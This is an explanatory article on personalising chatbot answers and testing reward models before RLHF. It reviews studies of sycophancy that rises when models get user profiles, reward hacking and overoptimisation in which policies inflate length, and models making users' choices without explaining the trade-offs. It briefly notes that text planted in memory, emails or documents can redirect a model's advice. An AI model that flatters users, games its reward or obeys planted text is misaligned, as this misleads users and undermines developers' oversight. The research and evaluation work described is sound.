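A personal score can rank several finished answers, including answers from different chatbots. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) measures how much users gain from choosing answers this way. The baseline always showed the answer from the chatbot with the highest average score across users. A router that chose among the chatbots' answers using only the prompt had a predicted win rate of 54% against this baseline. A router that also used the user's preferences reached 65%, so most of the gain came from personalisation.

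A 65% win rate could mean that all users gain equally, with a score gap of about 0.6 under the Bradley–Terry model, or that half of them prefer the routed answer 80% of the time and the other half gain nothing. The personalised router also picked chatbots with lower average benchmark scores, so a developer choosing by those scores would have missed the gain.

This kind of routing takes a lot of compute, because every chatbot has to answer every prompt before the router can choose. Picking a chatbot before any of them answers worked less well, because the router then has to predict what each one will write. Zervas also tried stating the user's preferences in the baseline chatbot's prompt. This worked about as well as personalised routing, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

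Text is a strong source of information about preferences outside chatbots too. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave GPT-5 item descriptions and people's past reviews from Amazon and Goodreads. Without training on these datasets, it recommended items about as well as a standard recommender system trained on around a million interactions. They attribute this to reviews mentioning characteristics that many items share, whereas a click records a single choice.

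### What a predicted win rate leaves open

Zervas calculated the 65% by using estimates of users' preferences to predict whether each user would prefer the routed answer or the baseline's. Users did not compare the two answers themselves. This method can overstate the gain if the same estimates are used both to choose the answers and to score them.

Suppose a user likes two answers equally, but her estimated scores differ by 0.6 by chance, with either answer equally likely to score higher. If the baseline's answer scores higher, the router shows it and ties with the baseline, which counts as a 50% win rate. If the other answer scores higher, the router switches to it, and the predicted win rate from the same estimate is 65%. The average predicted win rate is therefore 57%, although the true rate is 50%. Scoring the router with estimates fitted to a separate set of her choices would remove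 this error.

Asking users is a more direct check. *RouterJudge* proposes a system in which two competing routers each recommend a chatbot to answer a user's own question. The user votes for the answer they prefer without knowing which router chose which chatbot, and the vote counts for one router and against the other.

### A benchmark of personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can recognise the answer that suits a particular person. Its 2,830 questions, each from a different user, come from an earlier dataset that lists what each user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response using the list and another that deliberately avoided what was on it. The reward model has to score the first response higher.

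Five annotators rated the responses from 1 to 5. The preferred responses averaged about 4.9 for covering the user's list, and the rejected ones 1.5. The rejected responses also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so general quality partly indicates which response is preferred. Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the responses differ only in how well they suit the user.

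| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, as a judge | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a judge | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| InternLM2 7B, a scorer | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| VPL, personalised | 58.3% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| PAL, personalised | 48.8% | 49.3% | 51.5% |

The judges and the ordinary scorer received no information about the user. A model that could pick the preferred response in 52% of the pairs from general quality alone, and guessed on the rest, would reach 76%, about the same as the best result. The 76% is therefore a poor measure of how well reward models understand individuals. Gemini 3 Flash may also have an advantage because it wrote the responses. VPL and PAL normally learn from several of a user's choices, but the team had to adapt them to a dataset with one question per user, so their low scores are weak evidence against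 them.

Adding a user's past questions to the prompt made ordinary reward models less accurate. Accuracy improved when another model first turned that history into a list of what the user probably wanted. It often rose above that of models with no user information, but stayed far below the near-perfect accuracy possible with the user's real list. Working out what a person wants seems to be harder than checking whether an answer provides it.

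The team also tested whether scorers that do well on the benchmark lead to better personalised answers. They used six scorers to choose the best of 16 responses from a small chatbot, then to train that chatbot with reinforcement learning. A language model with access to each user's list graded the results. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these grades was 0.26 for choosing responses and 0.37 for training. Two earlier personalised benchmarks had lower correlations, of 0.03–0.14.

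Six models are too few to establish Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark is a faithful predictor. With six, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Measuring each model's accuracy to within about three points doesn't make up for having so few models.

### Real people and simulated users

PRISM and Community Alignment both contain real people's choices between chatbot responses, but the amount of data per person is very different. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) used both. Its PRISM data covered 1,029 people, with a median of 15 test pairs each. Its Community Alignment data covered 200 people, sampled from English-language users with at least 50 pairs, with a median of 225 pairs each.

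The number of comparisons from each person limits how well a model can fit individuals. Suppose the two responses in every pair differ by 1 in detail and a user is close to indifferent between them. The standard error of her fitted weight on detail is then about 2/√n, which is 0.52 after 15 comparisons and 0.13 after 225. With 15 comparisons, a weight of 1 is barely distinguishable from a weight of 0. If a personalised model shows no gain on PRISM, people may want similar things, or there may be too little data about each of them.

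Votes on a public leaderboard have the same problem. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Garbacea, Wang and Tan ranked chatbots separately for 115 active Chatbot Arena users. The average correlation between these personal rankings and the overall one was 0.04 or 0.43, depending on the rating method. These low correlations suggest that an overall ranking serves many users badly. But both methods used the same votes, so the gap between their results also suggests that one person's votes often can't determine a ranking of many chatbots.

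Zhang, Liu and August (2026) collected people's judgements of personalisation itself. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* studied how models extract facts about a user, select the relevant ones and work them into an answer. Scores from reward models trained to judge the final answers correlated only modestly with people's ratings.

Many reported gains come from simulated users, whose preferences follow a written description or a rule chosen by the researchers. Such tests can show whether a method recovers a preference that exists, but not whether real people have stable preferences of that kind. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) is partway between a simulation and a test with real users. It took 152 profiles from a nationally representative survey of people's values and tested answers in 1,501 situations where values conflict. Prompts that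 mentioned only the values relevant to the question worked better than prompts with the full profile or with demographic details. The gains varied with the user's priorities.

Personalisation can make answers worse for some users. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026) tested criteria tailored to each of 20 simulated users, who fell into four groups. The tailored criteria lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points in the group that used the system most and whose preferences changed often. The paper suggests that these preferences changed faster than the system could gather reliable evidence about them. This result comes from only a handful of the simulated users.

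### Agreeing with the user

A system that learns what a person likes to hear may learn to agree with her mistakes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested this by giving 14 language models the same scenarios with and without a matching user profile, drawn from 953 invented personas. The table shows how often the answers were sycophantic in medium-stakes scenarios.

| Model | Without profile | With matching profile |
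|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 42.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | 28.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Average of 14 models | 22.3% | 29.2% |

The average rose by about seven points, and by the same amount when the stakes were high. But the differences between models were far larger than the change a profile made to any of these six figures, and profiles had opposite effects on some of the 14 models. GPT-4o, the model behind the flattering ChatGPT update of 2025, was among the worst. Profiles therefore seem to amplify a tendency that depends mostly on how the developer trained the model.

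*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reports larger effects. Across 13 models, adding user profiles and retrieved memories lowered performance by an average of 62% on tests of sycophancy, 46% on tests of bringing up irrelevant personal details, and 42% on tests of narrowing responses to fit the user's known preferences.

Developers can control how strongly a chatbot personalises its responses. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used different instructions to do this. One was to use a memory where it was relevant and not to force in unrelated ones. Another was to make personalisation the primary goal and always look for a connection to the user's life, which seems likely to produce irrelevant details.

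### Political slant on real accounts

People worried about personalised news and search results long before chatbots. *Filter bubbles and affective polarization in user-personalized large language model outputs* (Lazovich) notes that researchers have linked personalised recommendations to filter bubbles, in which people mostly see content that confirms what they already believe.

The best evidence about chatbots comes from an experiment on real accounts, described in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) on CITP Blog, which is run by a Princeton research centre. It audited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states just before the midterm elections. The same political questions were asked four times from each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats are important because ChatGPT words its answers differently even with the same settings. Two language models then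 rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans), with no indication of which ones used memory.

Turning memory on moved ChatGPT's answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The answer moved a point or more towards the user's party in 19% of cases and a point or more away from it in 14%. The slant came mainly from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate outright, and its tone towards the candidates didn't change. Memory also affected a measure that needed no AI rater, reducing the share of answers to Democratic users that named the Republican candidate first from 56% to 48%.

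CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports a repeat of the experiment, run with 167 users a week after the election. Memory still changed the answers by more than the usual variation between runs. The shift towards the user's own party was slightly smaller, at 0.08 standard deviations, and could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). Both analyses are preliminary, but they suggest a real, small effect. Neither experiment tested whether a small slant could add up over many conversations.

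### Getting the user wrong

A few choices are easy to overinterpret. If someone who doesn't care about length chooses between a longer and a shorter answer three times, there is a one in four chance that she will pick the longer one every time or the shorter one every time. A system that stores this pattern as a preference will apply it to everything she asks.

*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) lists several errors of this kind. A system may base its answer on a guess about the user without saying so, or mention a known preference where it doesn't belong. It may also miss that the user's preferences have changed, and so give good advice "for the person the user used to be". A system can also annoy people by asking what they have already told it, so asking more questions doesn't always help.

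Even when a model correctly infers the style a user prefers, applying it can change the substance of an answer. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models on 20 choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as term or whole life insurance. When the models' memory held nothing relevant, they chose for the user without explaining the trade-off in at most 3% of answers. When it held a preference for short answers, the share rose to 38% for Gemini and 33% for DeepSeek, but was only 3% for the least affected model. A user who once asked for brevity probably didn't want the model to make these choices for her.

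Preferences planted in memory had a much stronger effect on some models, with DeepSeek choosing for the user in 95% of answers and Gemini in 80%. Planting the same kind of text in emails, search results or documents also worked, so someone else could change the advice the user gets.

Group labels can also lead to wrong inferences. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that dividing people into finer groups leaves fewer people in each and encourages unsupported assumptions about them. In their example, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size prefer option A. A model that reverses the two figures is wrong about both groups, yet it correctly predicts that half of all people prefer A. Accurate predictions for a whole population therefore don't show that a model is accurate for any group within it.

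A description of the user can also make a model's answers less accurate, even when the correct answers are the same for everyone. According to Help Net Security's *LLMs change their answers based on who's asking* (2026), MIT researchers put short invented biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. On the misconceptions test, all three models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B) were less accurate when the biography described someone with little formal education, and the drops were generally largest when the person was also a non-native English speaker. One model also refused to answer much more often for some users. These models are old, so the sizes of the drops may not apply to current systems.

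Leaving out such details is also risky. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues studied 1,200 people and describe a double bind for marginalised groups, who may get either stereotyped answers or generic ones that don't fit their lives.

In the same study, participants said they valued privacy, but they were twice as likely to share sensitive data from a chatbot's memory when offered $0.40. A user's consent on a settings page is therefore weak evidence that they have thought about what they are giving away. According to CITP Blog, chatbots often still have access to the user's full name and approximate location even when memory is switched off.

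### What to personalise and who decides

Personalising tone and level of detail is easy to justify, because one user's choice of a warm or brief style rarely harms anyone. The case for a common standard is clearest for facts, because a user may prefer an answer that confirms her mistake.

A developer can apply both rules by using the personal score to choose only among responses that pass the same checks for every user. Suppose a user believes that antibiotics cure colds, and her personal score is 3 for an answer that agrees, 2 for a tactful correction and 1 for a blunt one. Choosing by personal score alone would give her the false answer. If a factual check removes that answer first, the tactful correction has the highest score, so she still gets the tone she prefers.

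Limiting which weights can vary between users separates the two less reliably. If a learned feature combines warmth with agreement, a higher weight on warmth also rewards agreeing with mistakes. The common checks also have to cover omissions, because a short answer can be accurate and still leave out something the user needs. *Remembered as Brief* tried a two-stage method of answering, which in one set of tests cut the share of answers that chose for the user from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek and from 35% to 5% for Gemini.

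Values are harder to personalise. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* argues that a chatbot should reflect the user's priorities because requests for advice often have no single correct answer. This argument is persuasive when the user bears the consequences, as when she chooses her own insurance, but much less persuasive when she asks for help with something that would harm other people, who had no say in her profile.

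*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a few developers and researchers usually set the norms for everyone. The same group's earlier paper, *Personalisation within Bounds* (2023), proposed three tiers: governments set the outer limits, organisations that provide models can add their own, and users adapt the model within both. This stops users from switching off protections for others, but the developer still decides many disputed cases.

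Advocates of personalisation answer that a single model for everyone isn't neutral, because it follows the preferences of whoever wrote its instructions and labelled its data, and people with different views have to put up with it. Aldo Pacchiano, who helped develop PReF, says in Boston University's *Teaching AI to Personalize* that current models learn what most people tend to like, but "they're not actually learning what you like".

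They can also answer several specific objections. Sycophancy barely rose in some of the models that received profiles, so knowing the user doesn't inevitably increase it. Users can correct wrong inferences more easily when the system stores preferences as text they can read and edit, and in Zervas's study such text worked about as well as personalised routing. Selecting only the relevant values worked better than using the whole profile, so each answer may need less personal information than critics fear.

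These replies support a cautious form of personalisation, in which users state their preferences and can see what the system has stored. They are less convincing as a defence of profiles that a system infers silently from past conversations, because users can't correct a guess they don't know about. Developers who rely on such profiles also can't assume that a chatbot will respond to users as it does in tests on a fresh account. *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) reports that when 800 people put benchmark questions to their own ChatGPT and Gemini accounts, the chatbots behaved differently than in standard tests.

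## Testing a reward model before optimising against it

Testing a reward model takes far less compute than training a policy on it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports about eight minutes to test a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, and two days on 16 GPUs to train each policy. The first checks below need only comparisons that the developer kept out of training. Later ones need new labels, which cost more but can reveal errors that don't show up in the existing data.

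### Accuracy on new prompts and new people

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the annotator's choice higher. The developer should hold out whole prompts, because pairs from one prompt share responses that the model may have memorised. Holding out some annotators entirely also helps. If accuracy on new prompts is 74% for annotators in the training data but 66% for new annotators, the model has learned the tastes of particular annotators, and the remedy is to recruit more people. With 1,000 pairs in each test, the standard error of each figure is about 1.5 percentage points, or more if a few people supplied most of the labels.

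If accuracy is high on the training pairs and low on both tests, the network has overfitted. Lambert writes in *Reward Modeling* that developers usually make only one pass over the data to avoid this. But in one comparison by Malik and colleagues, eight of the 18 best reward models were trained for two passes, so the number of passes is worth testing.

The responses in the test should come from the policy that the developer plans to train. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model only on responses from other language models. It ranked 76% of pairs of such responses correctly, but only 59% of pairs from their starting policy. A second reward model, trained only on that policy's responses, ranked 63% of the pairs from other models correctly and 66% of the pairs from the policy. A developer who tested both reward models only on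 responses from other models would have picked the first, which was less accurate on the policy's responses.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Wu, who ran the experiment with swapped choices, also tested how well accuracy reveals wrong training labels. Wu flipped a random 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels. According to a curve fitted to the results, the average score gap halved at about 16% flipped labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Yet the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points at 10% flipped labels and by 4.5 points at 30%.

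The logistic loss explains most of this, because flipped labels shrink the fitted gaps. Flipping 30% of the labels turns a 70% majority for A into 58%, which cuts the best-fitting gap from 0.85 to 0.32. The order stays the same, so the accuracy does too, but a policy trained with the same β would move much less towards A.

With 10% of the labels flipped, the model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the clean model, although two clean models trained from different random starts would also disagree on some pairs. Accuracy barely changed because many of the reversals corrected the clean model's mistakes. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 for the clean model to 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped.

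Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels flipped, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, although the reward model's scores for them rose steadily with the number of candidates. The highest score rises with more candidates even if the scores are random numbers, and the highest of 64 would usually be more than two standard deviations above the average, so a rising reward is no evidence of better responses.

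A developer checking accuracy would have caught this extreme case, since accuracy had also fallen to chance. The experiment also used the clean reward model, rather than people, to judge quality. The intermediate cases are more worrying, because a developer who sees 66% accuracy has no clean model for comparison and can't tell that it should have been 67%.

Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did far more damage than flipping those on the 30% with the largest. This is puzzling, because the logistic loss gives more weight to labels that contradict a confident prediction. Someone should repeat the test before developers rely on the result.

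### Calibration

A reward model is well calibrated if people pick responses about as often as it predicts. To check this, a developer groups held-out pairs by the predicted chance that a person picks the higher-scored response. In the group with predictions near 90%, people should pick that response about 90% of the time. One label per pair is enough, because the check averages over many pairs.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average distance between predicted and observed rates. If half the pairs have predictions of 90% but people agree 80% of the time, and the other half have predictions of 60% and people agree 60% of the time, the error is 5 percentage points. Multiplying all the score gaps by 0.63 would correct the 90% predictions but lower the 60% predictions to 56%. A loss with an assumed rate of careless answers, like the one Christiano and colleagues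 used, may fit better because it mainly affects extreme predictions. If predictions are too confident at every level, the developer can shrink the scores or raise β.

Held-out labels usually contain the same errors as the training labels, so a reward model trained on many wrong labels can look well calibrated. Testing it on a few hundred pairs that several people have carefully relabelled would show that the gaps between its scores are too small.

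*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each test prompt has four responses, and the paper used Luce's ratio formula to convert a model's scores for them into the probability that each is the best. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too, but the calibration and accuracy rankings differed enough that neither measure can replace the other.

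### Consistency across triples

The next check is whether the Bradley–Terry formula fits people's choices at all. Suppose people pick A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, so the odds are 7 to 3 in both cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so people should pick A over C with odds of 49 to 9, or about 84% of the time.

Now suppose people pick A over C 70% of the time, and the developer has 200 labels for each pair. The log-odds of a 70% split are 0.85, but the model predicts 1.69 for A over C, which is about 0.85 too high. The variance of each estimated log-odds is about 1 / (200 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 0.024. The comparison uses three of these estimates, so its standard error is √0.071, or 0.27. The gap is therefore about 3.2 standard errors. With 20 labels per pair it would be only one standard error, so ordinary datasets can't support this check.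 A developer who tests 50 triples can expect two or three of them to miss by more than two standard errors by chance.

Replacing the logistic curve with a normal one would not help, because the normal curve predicts 85%. The error has at least two plausible causes. If A and B are near-copies, their noise is correlated, so a small improvement can win 70% of comparisons even though both do about equally well against C. That would require a choice model that includes the correlation. The same figures also arise if 70% of people always rank the responses A, B, C and the other 30% always rank them C, B, A. Each person is then consistent, and no choice model for a single typical person is right.

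The developer needs annotator codes and some repeated questions to separate the two. If A had beaten C less than half the time, the majority preferences would form a cycle. A model that scores pairs would then be worth trying, again after checking whether the cycle appears in individual annotators' preferences or comes from pooling them.

### Errors by group of annotators

Overall accuracy can hide a group for which the model performs badly. If accuracy is 78% on 900 pairs from one group and 50% on 100 pairs from another, overall accuracy is still about 75%.

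Accuracy alone doesn't show why the second group differs, but a developer can learn more by fitting a number k for each group so that σ(k × predicted gap) best matches the group's picks. A k near 1 means the scores fit the group as they are. A k of 0.5 means its members broadly agree with the model's ranking but choose less reliably or care less about the differences, so the developer could keep the scores and give the group its own k. If k is negative, its members tend to prefer what the model scores lower, so the group needs different scores.

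A k near 0 may mean that the group is guessing or that it wants something unrelated to the score. Asking some of the questions again after a few days can show which is true.

### Edits that should not matter

A developer can test which features affect a reward model's scores by changing one feature of a response and scoring it again. Useful edits include adding sentences that repeat earlier ones, opening with praise for the user's question, and removing headings without changing the text. The developer should divide the change in score by the model's typical score gap, because the study of soft targets found that compressed scores change less with every edit. *RM-Bench* (2024) offers ready-made pairs in which style and substance favour different responses. Reward models that did better on it also chose better answers to code and mathematics problems.

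Tests of a reward model should combine edits as well as make them one at a time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, removed formatting from 18,537 responses. Deleting headings and bold type lowered the average score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting all three lowered it by 0.49, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. Their reward model apparently gave a response most of the credit for formatting if it had any formatting at all, so a test of lists alone would have suggested that lists hardly matter.

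A large reaction to an edit doesn't by itself show how far a policy will exploit it. For that, the same paper looks at how a feature varies with the reward among responses to the same prompt. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(η · r), where η is small, and then rescales. Differentiating the average of a feature f with respect to η gives

change in average f ≈ η · Cov(f, r)

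where Cov is the covariance. If the longer of a policy's answers to a prompt tend to score higher, training will at first make its answers longer, whatever the reason for those scores. When a developer replaces one reward model with another, r becomes the difference between the two models' scores, and the formula predicts how behaviour will change as a result.

Wang and colleagues tested this in 54 training runs with a policy of 1.7 billion parameters. They altered how much a reward model valued headings, lists, closing summaries and links to resources, and fixed their forecasts before training. The covariance correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was stable. With one fitted scaling factor per feature, it explained 82% of the variation in headings, lists and length after 200 steps. A forecast based on the edit tests explained only 50%, mainly because it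 missed changes in length.

The 82% excludes two of the eight altered reward models because response length ran out of control under them. The rule for such exclusions was set in advance, but runaway length is what a developer would most want to foresee. For three ordinary upgrades of the reward model, the forecast explained 66% without any refitting. The forecast needs only a few responses per prompt and their scores, so it adds little work to the edit test.

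When an edit test fails, the best remedy is usually new data, such as pairs in which the better response is shorter or plainer. A length penalty is quicker, but it also penalises answers that need to be long.

### Fresh judgements and overoptimisation

The most direct check is to ask people whether they prefer the responses that the reward model scores highest. The developer generates 16 responses to each of 400 new prompts and asks people to compare the highest-scoring response with a randomly chosen one of the others. Suppose the reward model predicts that the highest-scoring response will win 80% of these comparisons, but people choose it only 65% of the time, with a standard error of 2.4 points. Selecting by score has then favoured responses that the model overrates. Accuracy and calibration can still be good on ordinary held-out pairs, because those pairs contain few such responses.

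Overoptimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the reward model's score but makes the answers worse. Suppose people like longer answers up to about 400 words and find anything beyond that tedious, but the training data contain few answers that long. The reward model may learn that every extra 100 words adds a point, and the policy then learns to write 1,000 words. Errors unrelated to quality do less harm. If quality and error are independent and both normally distributed, selecting more strictly for high scores improves average quality by less and less, but never reduces it.

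The classic measurements come from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one large reward model as the truth, trained smaller ones on its labels, and optimised against the smaller ones. The true score rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, they described the gain in true score as

gain = d · (a − b · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. Choosing the best of N responses produces a divergence of log N − (N − 1) / N. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best of 64 has a d of 1.8 and gains 1.15. The gain peaks at 1.25 when N is about 1,400, and it declines after that. Human judgements of the best of 64 could therefore look reassuring even though a policy that moves much further would get worse.

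*The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that this design weakens conclusions about deployed systems because a reward model stood in for people. The simulated annotators also always picked the response with the higher true score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds Bradley–Terry noise to the labels and varies the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. This is closer to a real developer's situation, though a reward model still supplies the true scores.

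According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), DPO and related methods, which skip the reward model, deteriorate in a similar way when the policy moves far from its starting point. A larger reward model may help. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised their scores by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

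Wang and colleagues also tried to forecast overoptimisation, measured as the gap between the reward model's score and that of two stronger reward models. Their predicted ranking of the altered reward models by this gap was nearly right for the first 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the true ranking of these models had reversed, although the ranking of the ordinary upgrades held. A test before training is therefore reliable for only a limited number of steps. Developers should save the policy at intervals, have people compare each saved version with an earlier one, and stop training when the win rate no longer rises.

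### When an accurate reward model trains a policy slowly

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be poor for training. Suppose it scores a policy's usual answers to a prompt 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, in the right order, and scores gibberish that the policy never writes −1. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it, in proportion to the difference. The usual answers are almost tied, so training changes the policy very little.

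Razin and colleagues measure this by reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

when the other terms in the bound stay the same. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The bound also applies to the true reward, however accurate the reward model is.

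They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with six reward models, after putting all the scores on a common scale. They made one of these by taking the reward model that defined true quality and shrinking the gaps between its scores without changing their order. This model had perfect accuracy, but true quality rose much more slowly with it than with others whose accuracy on the policy's responses was 59–66%. For the first few passes over the data, some of those less accurate models worked better than the true reward.

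The advantage didn't last with longer training, as true quality levelled off sooner under the inaccurate models and sometimes fell. Accurate models also reached a given quality with less change from the starting policy. High variance isn't enough without accuracy either. In another test, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score but not in the true score. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the early gain best, with a correlation of 0.94, but that comes from only six reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the point.

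Reward variance depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one chatbot may work badly for another. A developer can measure this variance by scoring about ten of the chatbot's responses to each of a few hundred prompts. The variance doesn't matter when the reward model is only used to choose the best of N responses.

A related problem can occur even when scores are well spread. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy that settles on mediocre responses. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all others have a reward of −1. In the paper's simplified model, a response's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the difference between the response's reward and the average reward. The mediocre response's probability therefore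 grows about 90 times as fast as the best one's, and the policy can stay stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response a low score would speed up training. This is a reason not to count all errors equally, though a developer rarely knows which errors are helpful.

### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. They cover factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In every category but the last, the reward model has to pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

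Malik and colleagues compared these scores with results from two uses of reward models. They had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses on seven tasks, and they used 17 to train policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Other teams have related plain ranking accuracy to the results of training. Shang and colleagues tested 13 reward models on each of four policies, treating another reward model's scores as the ground truth. *R-Align* (2026) studied judges that write out their reasons, and also tested a score that requires both the verdict and the reasons to be right.

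| Measure | Outcome | Correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 score | Best of 16 | 0.87 | Malik and colleagues |
| RewardBench 2 score | Trained policy | 0.72, or −0.72 without three deliberately bad models | Calculated from Malik and colleagues' results |
| Ranking accuracy | Trained policy | Below 0.4, sometimes negative | Shang and colleagues |
| Judge's verdicts | Trained policy | 0.22–0.38 | *R-Align* |
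| Judge's verdicts and reasons (HelpSteer3) | Trained policy | 0.95 | *R-Align* |
| Reward variance | Trained policy, after one pass | 0.83 | Razin and colleagues |

Differences in how the reward models were trained explain the change of sign in the second row. Three scored very badly on the benchmark because the team had trained them on flipped labels, and two of these produced the two worst policies. Nine of the others started from the same language model as the policy and were trained on the same prompts. Their benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69, but their policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The remaining five started from a different language model or were trained on different prompts. They scored 66–73 on the benchmark, but their policies scored only 54.5–58.5. The benchmark could therefore be used to identify broken reward models, but not to choose the best of the rest.

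Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model itself. They found the same pattern with other benchmarks. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and training results among top models. Benchmarks of personal preferences have so far been no better at predicting training results.

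Shang and colleagues tried to improve accuracy as a measure by ignoring a wrong ranking when the rejected responses all score below the policy's average, since training won't favour them. This usually raised the correlation, but it stayed below 0.4. The 0.95 for judges with sound reasons is much more impressive. However, the judges' plain accuracy on that test ranged only from 73% to 76%, which is too narrow for accuracy to predict much, so the result needs repeating with a wider range of judges.

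A good benchmark score is useful evidence that a reward model will work well for choosing among finished responses. It is also a reason to shortlist the model for policy training, but a short training run followed by human comparisons is a better way to choose from the shortlist.

### Deciding what to change

If several checks fail at once, it makes sense to fix the data first, because a new loss or choice model fitted to the wrong comparisons will learn the same mistakes.

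| Decision | Results that point to it | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the default | Accuracy is near the limit set by people's own consistency, predicted pick rates match, and people prefer the selected responses about as often as predicted | Train with a moderate β and repeat the human check on saved policies |
| Change the loss | The order is right but the gaps are too large or small, or the model misses small decisive differences despite reliable labels | Use recorded strengths or shares of votes, allow for careless answers, or try NormBT |
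| Change the choice model | Triples fail within one person's choices, or confidence is wrong for some topics or annotators | Fit k separately, add correlated noise, or score pairs if real cycles remain |
| Collect different data | Accuracy falls on new people or the policy's own responses, irrelevant edits move the score, or people reject the selected responses | Recruit more people and label the policy's own responses, matched for length and format |
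| Split by user | Some people's picks run against the score, and they repeat those picks when asked again | Fit personal weights on shared features |
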